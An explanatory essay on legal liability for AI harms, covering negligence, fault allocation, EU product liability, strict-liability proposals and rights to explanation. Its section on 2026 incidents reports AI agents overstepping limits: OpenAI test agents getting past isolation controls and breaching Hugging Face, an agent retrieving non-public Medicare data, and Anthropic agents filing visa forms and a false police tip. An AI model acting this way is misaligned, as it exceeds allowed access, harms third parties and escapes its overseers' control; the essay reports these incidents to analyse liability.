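An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Vicarious liability requires that another person committed a wrong, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. But a hospital is liable when a radiologist it employs carelessly accepts an AI tool's output.

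Some organisations also owe a non-delegable duty, which means they remain liable for a task even if they give it to somebody else. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust, a body that runs public hospitals in England. Diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in a diagnostic tool, even if it chose and tested the tool carefully. The trust can then claim a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. The trust, rather than the patient, therefore has to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault.

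Who bears the loss is less clear if no company was at fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the established rule that an organisation that outsources an integral part of its functions is liable for the contractor's negligence. But a tool can miss a tumour even though its developer took every reasonable precaution. Clyde & Co expects a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output to have a good defence, and the patient may then have to pursue the companies that developed or supplied the tool. If those companies were careful too, it is doubtful whether the trust would be liable under its non-delegable duty.

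### General-purpose models

The diagnostic tool may run on a general-purpose model developed by another company. The taskforce thinks the model's developer is unlikely to owe the patient a duty if the harm came from an unforeseeable or poorly tested use of the model. Such a model has so many uses that it may be hard to show the developer should have foreseen any particular one.

Developers of general-purpose models are also unlikely to be liable for deliberate misuse. The taskforce compares them to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes. A developer might be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, but the taskforce expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread harm than misuse of a knife.

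A company that builds an application on someone else's model may be liable to the hospital for a failure that started in the model, but unable to recover the money because its contract with the model's developer limits the developer's liability. The company may then bear the loss even though it had no access to the model and little chance to prevent the failure.

An essay in Noema makes a related criticism of American negligence law. A developer that takes all the standard precautions is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around them, even if its engineers knew the precautions would probably fail. This gives a developer little reason to do better than the rest of its industry, which is a serious weakness if the industry's precautions are poor.

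A developer is in a weaker legal position when it offers the model directly to the public, because it can see how people use the model. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a young man's suicide and that OpenAI should have protected vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to contact crisis resources. The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI did enough, and less about whether it could have foreseen that people in distress would talk to a chatbot.

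### The excuse that the AI did it

Courts and legislatures have been reluctant to excuse companies that blame their own software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer whose grandmother had died that passengers could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

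The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but it is close to the taskforce's view of English law. If a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, a court will probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. A clear warning that nobody has checked the output may change that.

A regional court in Munich went further in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had said a publishing house ran subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable and granted an interim injunction. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check them, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The Canadian tribunal had likewise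 seen no reason why customers should check one page of an airline's website against another. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International. An injunction stops the false statement but does not compensate the publisher for lost subscribers, who might be hard to count.

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The claimant still has to prove the claim.

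### Whose tool is an agent?

If an AI agent is a tool, the agent can't be blamed, but courts must still decide who is using it. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, faced this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop enabling the assistant to use Amazon's store.

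The appeals court cancelled that order because Amazon was unlikely to win. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the decision depended on how the assistant works. The browser on the user's computer loads the Amazon page. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It was also wary of stretching a criminal law to cover new technology, because under Amazon's theory the users themselves might be committing a crime.

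The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" in these laws. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) points out that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

In the Canadian and German cases the company was responsible for its software's words, but here the court attributed the agent's conduct to the customer, partly because the customer had asked the assistant to go to Amazon. The result also depended on which computer the agent used to contact Amazon, a detail few customers know. If the agent had run on Perplexity's own servers and contacted Amazon from there, the court might have found that Perplexity had gained access, even though the customer would have typed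 the same request.

### Dividing a loss of 100,000

When several parties are at fault, a court also has to decide how much each of them pays. Suppose a wholesaler keeps 100,000 worth of frozen fish in a warehouse, where an AI system controls the refrigeration. A sensor fails, the system lets the fish thaw, and all of it spoils. Leaving aside their contracts, a court finds three parties at fault:

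- the warehouse company, which is the deployer and ignored earlier faults, 60%;
- the developer, which never tested what the system would do if a sensor failed, 30%;
- the wholesaler, which is the claimant and overlooked a temperature alert, 10%.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full amount the defendants owe from any one of them, and that defendant can then recover the others' shares. English law generally applies joint and several liability when defendants cause the same damage.

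The wholesaler's own 10% is contributory negligence, which in England reduces the award to 90,000. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) illustrates contributory negligence with the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous and a safer one exists. Until 1945, English courts generally gave nothing to a claimant who was partly at fault, and a few American states still apply that rule.

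The choice between these rules matters most when a liable party cannot pay. The table shows who bears the loss, assuming an insolvent deployer pays nothing.

| Rule | Everyone can pay | The deployer is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Deployer 60,000, developer 30,000, claimant 10,000 | Developer 30,000, claimant 70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Deployer 60,000, developer 30,000, claimant 10,000 | Developer 90,000, claimant 10,000 |
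| Insolvent party's share divided among the rest | Deployer 60,000, developer 30,000, claimant 10,000 | Developer 75,000, claimant 25,000 |
| Contributory negligence as a complete bar | Claimant 100,000 | Claimant 100,000 |

The third rule comes from an American model law of 1977. It divides the deployer's unpaid 60,000 between the developer and the claimant in proportion to their fault, three to one. So the developer pays another 45,000 and the claimant bears another 15,000.

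Several liability leaves most of the loss with the claimant, who was least at fault. Joint and several liability moves that loss to the developer, which then pays three times its share of the blame. That can seem harsh, but a developer can choose its customers, require them to carry insurance or charge more to those that look unreliable. A patient or a loan applicant usually can't do any of this, so there is a good argument for making the developer bear the risk that a customer is insolvent.

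Contracts can change who finally pays. If the deployer had agreed to reimburse the developer for all claims, a solvent deployer would end up paying 90,000 and the developer nothing, although the developer was 30% at fault. Such a clause gives the developer less reason to test the sensors.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Colorado has legislated on both problems for some AI decisions. A law signed in May 2026 covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and housing. It sets out how courts allocate fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law's main duties start on 1 January 2027, though a legal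 challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them.

Developers and deployers are liable according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended and the system materially influenced the decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the law voids contract clauses that shift liability for discrimination from one company to the other. The reimbursement clause in the warehouse example would therefore be void in a discrimination case, and the developer would bear its own 30%.

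Goodwin also reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability, which would prevent a victim of discrimination from collecting an insolvent lender's share from the developer. That reading may go too far, because the bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly (2026) said only that the relevant section did not create joint and several liability, "except to the extent permitted under other law". If the final law kept that exception, a victim could still collect the whole sum from the developer where another Colorado law allowed it.

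### Could the loan applicant sue?

Negligence law is harder to apply to the wrongly refused loan than to the missed tumour, because the applicant lost only money. English courts are slow to recognise a duty of care for purely financial losses, which can spread to many people. They usually look for signs that the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. The lender assessed the application for its own purposes and did not have to lend to anyone. The lender's vicarious liability for its reviewer makes little difference without a duty of care. The developer never dealt with the applicant, and its model worked as intended.

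The data supplier is a better party to sue. In *Durkin v DSG Retail* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found that a bank had been careless in reporting a customer's default to credit reference agencies without investigating his claim that he had cancelled the agreement. He received £8,000 for the damage to his credit, but nothing for his much larger claim over a lost house purchase in Spain. But unlike Durkin, who was the bank's customer, our applicant has never dealt with the data supplier.

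Causation is simple for anyone who can see the file, since the correct score was 615 and the cut-off was 600. But the applicant does not know either number, or that the file contains a stranger's late payment. A court may be generous to claimants whose opponents failed to keep records, but that does not help someone who does not realise there is anything to sue about. Even an applicant who found out might not think it worthwhile, because if borrowing elsewhere cost an extra 900 in interest, a lawyer could easily cost more. Moffatt could pursue a claim of similar size because the tribunal was cheap to use and a screenshot showed the chatbot's false promise.

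Data protection law may serve the applicant better, although the taskforce left it out of its statement. The GDPR requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and Article 82 entitles people to compensation if an organisation harms them by breaching the regulation. The organisation is then liable unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. If several organisations are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all of it. The applicant would still have to discover the false record, but would then have less to prove. In Colorado, the applicant could ask the lender to correct the record and have a person reconsider the refusal, but the rule on dividing fault would not apply, because nobody discriminated.

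The night-shift worker has a weaker case. The file was accurate and everyone took care, so a negligence claim fails even if the worker can reconstruct how the model arrived at the score. Strict product liability would not help either, because in Britain it generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and it does not cover purely financial loss. A discrimination claim might succeed if the model's penalty for late-night shopping mostly affected a legally protected group, such as an ethnic minority. Otherwise, English law does settle the case, as the taskforce says, by leaving the loss with the worker.

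## Proposals to make developers pay without proof of fault

The night-shift worker would lose in an English court because nobody had been careless. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule for dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner must compensate anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. After AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, politicians in Europe and the United States took up the idea of making AI developers pay on similar terms.

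### The argument for strict liability

Someone injured by a complex system cannot see how its developer trained or tested it, and may need expensive experts to show that a reasonable developer would have done better. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. American law calls blasting "ultrahazardous" because debris can land somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful, and it makes whoever does the blasting pay for the damage. Porcaro argues that if the same rule applied to AI, judges and juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

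The developer is also better placed than the victim to prevent the harm. Suppose a safety test would cost a developer 200,000 a year and prevent 300,000 worth of harm, but none of its competitors runs such a test. A court might well decide that skipping it was not careless, in which case the developer saves 200,000 and its victims lose 300,000. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm, so skipping the test would leave it 100,000 worse off. It would therefore have a reason to run the test even if its competitors don't.

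Some harm will remain even after every worthwhile precaution. If that harm costs $10 million a year and the developer has five million customers, the developer can cover it by charging each customer $2 more a year, whereas a single victim would have to bear the loss alone.

Finally, because strict liability does not depend on blame, a court could compensate victims without first settling the dispute over responsibility gaps.

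Porcaro admits that American courts might not accept the comparison with dynamite. They have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that risk injury or property damage, and would have to extend it to cover stolen data or lost money.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. Directive 2024/2853 makes clear that it does. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet.

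The European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name. If a diagnostic tool runs on another company's general-purpose model and the model is defective, an injured patient can claim full compensation from either company. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

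The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect. A developer cannot make a dangerous product acceptable just by listing everything that might go wrong.

This test is less strict than the rule for tigers. Suppose a diagnostic tool misses two tumours in every hundred, while good radiologists miss five. A patient whose tumour the tool missed has suffered serious harm, but a court might find that the public was not entitled to expect a better tool. The court has to decide whether the tool was safe enough rather than whether the developer was careful enough, and that may be nearly as hard to decide.

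According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour, such as a machine that keeps learning, should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. If Matthias's lift learned a way of moving that injured a passenger, its manufacturer could not escape liability just by saying that the lift had learned the movement on its own.

But the manufacturer also does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer might use this defence for behaviour that no existing test could have revealed. It is unclear how courts will reconcile the defence with the preamble. National governments can remove the defence for particular kinds of product when the public interest justifies it.

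### Getting at the evidence

The directive also makes its own requirements easier to prove. Suppose a patient's tumour grew untreated because the diagnostic tool had marked the scan as clear. The case could go as follows:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. It can protect trade secrets, and can require the developer to present technical material in a form that people can understand.
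3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the tool was defective.
4. If the developer complies but the material is too complex for the patient to prove the case, the patient need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The court then presumes the rest.
5. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

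These rules deal with much of the problem of opaque systems. But the patient first has to suspect the tool, and may struggle to make even a plausible case if the hospital never mentioned using one.

### Which losses count

Under the directive, only natural persons can receive compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table assumes in each case that the software was defective and caused the loss.

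| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tumour grows because a diagnostic tool missed it | Yes | It is a personal injury |
| An AI agent erases someone's family photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money | The data were private |
| An AI agent erases a company's customer records | No | The data were professional |
| A wholesaler's frozen fish spoil in an automated warehouse | No | The fish were business property |
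| An AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice from its user's account | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A lender's model wrongly refuses a loan | No | The loss is purely financial |

The loan applicant's extra 900 in interest is therefore outside the directive, even though a court might accept that the model should have detected the mismatched record. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves either. The applicant also could not use the directive against the data supplier for the false late payment, because information is not a product. A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the refusal would count as damage under the directive. But the applicant would still have to persuade a court that the scoring model was unsafe, a term that does not fit easily with a system that only produces a number.

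The directive's exclusion of financial losses matters more as people let agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The directive gives these customers no claim against the agent's developer, though a contract or another law might.

One reason for limiting purely financial claims is that the losses can spread widely, which makes English courts wary of them too. Another is that other laws, including the GDPR, already cover some of these losses. Still, the directive gives the least help with the usual decisions of scoring systems.

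### The agents that broke out in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its systems and of OpenAI's research systems.

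Porcaro cites reports that OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that other services had also been affected (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*). In August, OpenAI published a detailed technical account. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments.

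Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court in September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The nonprofit wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

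This incident supports strict liability less than it first appears to, because if OpenAI ignored clear warnings, a court might find it negligent under existing law. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and attracted a lot of attention, and OpenAI then published an account of its own failures. The victim of a less famous incident might have no such account to help prove negligence. The EU directive would not help Hugging Face, because it is a company.

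The Australian incident took longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents that the government released in November:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, which somebody had asked to research medical spending, enters a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieves both public and non-public data.
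- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, using an address where members of the public report security problems.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable.

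The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email. Australian officials were therefore slow too, but the longest delay was the 83 days before OpenAI told anyone at the agency. During that time, Australian officials who did not know about the breach could not ask OpenAI to account for it.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected.

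Anthropic's agents also caused problems. According to Kahn, an internal research agent tried to fill in American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete, and the police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic appears to have discovered both incidents months later, while reviewing its logs. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose any such incidents immediately and help repair the damage. Strict liability does not directly make developers disclose incidents, and it may even tempt them to keep quiet, because they have to pay for every harm they admit to.

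### Who would pay under the new proposals

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Strict liability already covers the charger, and the EU's new product liability directive will cover software that does similar damage. She wants the law to go further and cover testing and development too. That could have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during an internal test.

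Reviving the 2022 draft would not by itself make developers pay without proof of fault, because claimants would still have to show that someone was at fault. The draft would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume that a proven fault had led to the AI system's output. It would also have covered any kind of loss that national law recognised, so it might have helped the loan applicant more than the product directive does. The night-shift worker would have gained nothing from it, because nobody was at fault.

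The American SAFE AI Act would go further in some ways. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Hugging Face seems to be the sort of third party this rule is meant to protect. A customer whose own agent pays the wrong person may not count as a third party. The loan applicant is a third party, but the model treated the false record exactly as its developer intended, so a lender could argue that the model took no unintended action. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for people who make or use advanced models.

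According to Stanciuc, Altman has suggested a narrower framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It would be easier to pass than a general law and would leave out most small developers, but it would also leave out scoring models and diagnostic tools, which can do a lot of harm even though they can't carry out cyberattacks. In its policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule may be sensible security policy, but a developer could use it to argue that a company with weak defences should bear part of its own loss.

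### The case against

The main objection in Brussels is that the EU already has enough rules. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, said the Act was already a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, also considers it sufficient. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks. The Commission has been able to fine them for failing to do so since August 2026, and has already asked several companies about their safety practices. A developer that does everything the regulator asks but still has to pay for an accident may reasonably question the value of the regulator's approval.

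This argument is stronger about prevention than about compensation. A fine does not go to the person who was hurt, and regulators cannot investigate every case. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so in practice the Act covers less than its text suggests. The argument also has critics on the centre-right, including Axel Voss, a German conservative who has complained that companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models.

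Cost is a more serious objection. A developer captures only part of the benefit of a good system, because some of it goes to patients who live longer or borrowers who pay less. If the developer has to pay for all the harm the system causes, it may abandon a product that would have done more good than harm. It can raise its prices to cover the expected harm only if it can estimate that harm, and a small company with a new product often can't.

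Kahn warns that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI. A developer that lets anyone download a model cannot monitor how people use it or take it back, so it might stop releasing models. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software reduces this risk but leaves some victims with no developer to sue. Kahn adds that developers might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for a hospital's mistakes with its tool might prefer to sell diagnoses itself, because it could then control how staff used the tool.

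### Whether liability changes conduct

Much of the case for strict liability rests on predictions about how companies would act if they responded sensibly to costs. Porcaro argues that heavy financial penalties would encourage better safeguards. The economist Dean Baker makes a similar argument about fines and prison in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026). Neither shows that liability has changed how an AI company behaves, and there are few cases to study.

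Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 1994 the United States ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents then became less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. JPMorgan's warning therefore makes some sense, because customers who know they will bear the loss may think harder before giving an agent their passwords. But the comparison does not extend to Hugging Face or a loan applicant, because neither chose to use the system that harmed them.

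Compensation may also be too small to matter when a dangerous failure happens to do little damage. Porcaro describes the data that OpenAI's agents reportedly took as fairly harmless, mainly answers to a test. Paying for investigation and repairs would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, although the same failure could have been disastrous at a bank or a hospital. Liability is also too weak a deterrent when the damage exceeds what the developer is worth. A developer worth 2 billion that causes 20 billion in damage can lose only 2 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the other 18 billion in damage.

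### Whether insurers would cover the risk

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. It would get victims paid, and insurers could charge careful developers less or refuse to cover reckless ones. Insurers would then judge a developer's precautions before an accident, with their own money at stake.

But to set a fair premium, an insurer needs to estimate how often things go wrong. Car insurers have data on millions of past accidents, whereas AI agents have been breaking into other people's systems for only a few months, as far as anyone knows. Many losses may also occur at once. Unlike a house fire, which rarely spreads to many other homes, a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of businesses on the same day.

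Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, while the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for some AI failures since 2018. Insurers can limit their payouts, but the EU directive does not let governments cap what a manufacturer owes, so a developer would have to pay anything above its policy's limit itself. The Commission must report on whether product liability insurance is available, but its first report is not due until December 2030.

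If the liable company is insolvent or no company is liable, the directive lets governments compensate victims through a fund, preferably without using taxpayers' money. A levy on developers could pay for it. Such a fund might compensate a patient harmed by a bankrupt company's diagnostic tool. Under the directive, it would cover only the kinds of damage in the table's first two rows, so the loan applicant and the night-shift worker would need a different fund.

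## The right of affected people to an explanation

Neither the loan applicant nor the night-shift worker could claim money under most of these proposals, but both could still ask why the lender refused them. On one view, people are owed, first of all, reasons they can check and contest, whoever is to blame. An applicant who has never paid late but learns that a late payment lowered their score by 45 points can see that the lender has made a mistake and ask it to score the application again.

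### Owing someone reasons

In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), the philosopher Angela Smith argues that being responsible for something means that others can, in principle, ask us to justify it. One of her examples is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody chooses to forget, but the friend can still ask for an explanation, because what we forget often reflects what we think is important. Whether the friend should blame us is a separate question.

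Smith's answerability is narrower than Kiener's. Kiener's lorry driver owes the family an answer because he contributed to the death, whereas Smith asks people to justify only what reflects their own judgement. The lender's staff judged that late payments should count, that the data supplier was reliable and that 600 was the right cut-off, so the applicant can ask them to defend those judgements. The night-shift worker can ask only why the lender let a model count midnight shopping against people without checking it, because nobody at the lender ever judged that shopping at midnight makes someone a bad risk.

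Mark Coeckelbergh applied a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020). He treats responsibility as a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, and argues that the person who acts owes the other an explanation. If so, an explanation that only an engineer can follow is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about legal rights to an explanation. Even an accurate account of what drove a decision is not meaningful to someone who cannot use it to contest or correct the decision. In India, that person may be reading the account in a second language on a basic phone.

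Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish helping people contest a past decision from helping them get a better one next time, which they call recourse. Telling a refused applicant to earn more and apply again is recourse, because it assumes that the refusal was correct and expects the applicant to change. To contest a refusal, the applicant needs evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision.

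Some philosophers doubt that companies owe individuals this much. Human loan officers often gave poor reasons or none, so the demand may hold software to a higher standard than people. Grote himself, writing with Paulo in 2025, argued that most laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. They preferred a system like the approval of medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a product is safe and patients don't need to understand how it works. Such an institution might well catch a model that gives lower scores to night workers. But it would not catch the false late payment, because the model was working properly and the error was in a single file, where probably only the applicant could recognise it at a glance.

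### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. An automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

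CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for this, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, for guidance. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), came more than five years after CK had won her case.

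The Court held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of such decisions. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The word "actually" means that if the company told CK about one score while the operator relied on another, it must explain how it arrived at the score that led to the refusal.

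An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, the values it gave CK for each factor, and a year's worth of comparable scores so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to give an explanation because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that telling CK how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

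A short explanation is easier to read than a formula but harder to verify. CK had already received one that appeared to be untrue, and an expert with the formula might have been able to prove it. The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR. If our lender claimed that its 45-point deduction was secret, a regulator could keep the number confidential and still tell the applicant that a late payment was decisive.

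The applicant may not need an explanation of the model. The GDPR also lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them and find out where the data came from, if that information is available. The Court identified this general right of access as the way to check that data are correct. The right applies even if a human made the decision, so the lender could not avoid it by pointing to its reviewer. A request would reveal both the late payment and the supplier's name, but the applicant would have to think to make one.

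### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds another right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

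Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will probably be used mainly when a human really did take part in the decision. Suppose the lender's reviewer had spent an hour on the file before refusing the loan. The right that CK relied on might not apply, because it mainly concerns solely automated decisions (including, since the SCHUFA ruling, scores that others rely on heavily). Article 86 could still apply, since the refusal was based partly on the score. Huang and Grote point out that a decision involving both a human and a model is harder to contest, because the applicant also needs to know how the human interpreted the model's output.

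The lender may not know enough about a model it bought to explain it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply a document describing what their explanations mean, which deployers could use to write their own explanations for affected people.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally started to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. The postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*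 concludes that Article 86 will have little practical reach before then.

The exemption for older systems covers almost the whole Act, including Article 86, so a private lender that keeps an old model unchanged may never owe anyone an explanation under that article. An applicant could argue that there is no need to wait because the annex already lists credit scoring, but the exemption makes that argument difficult to win.

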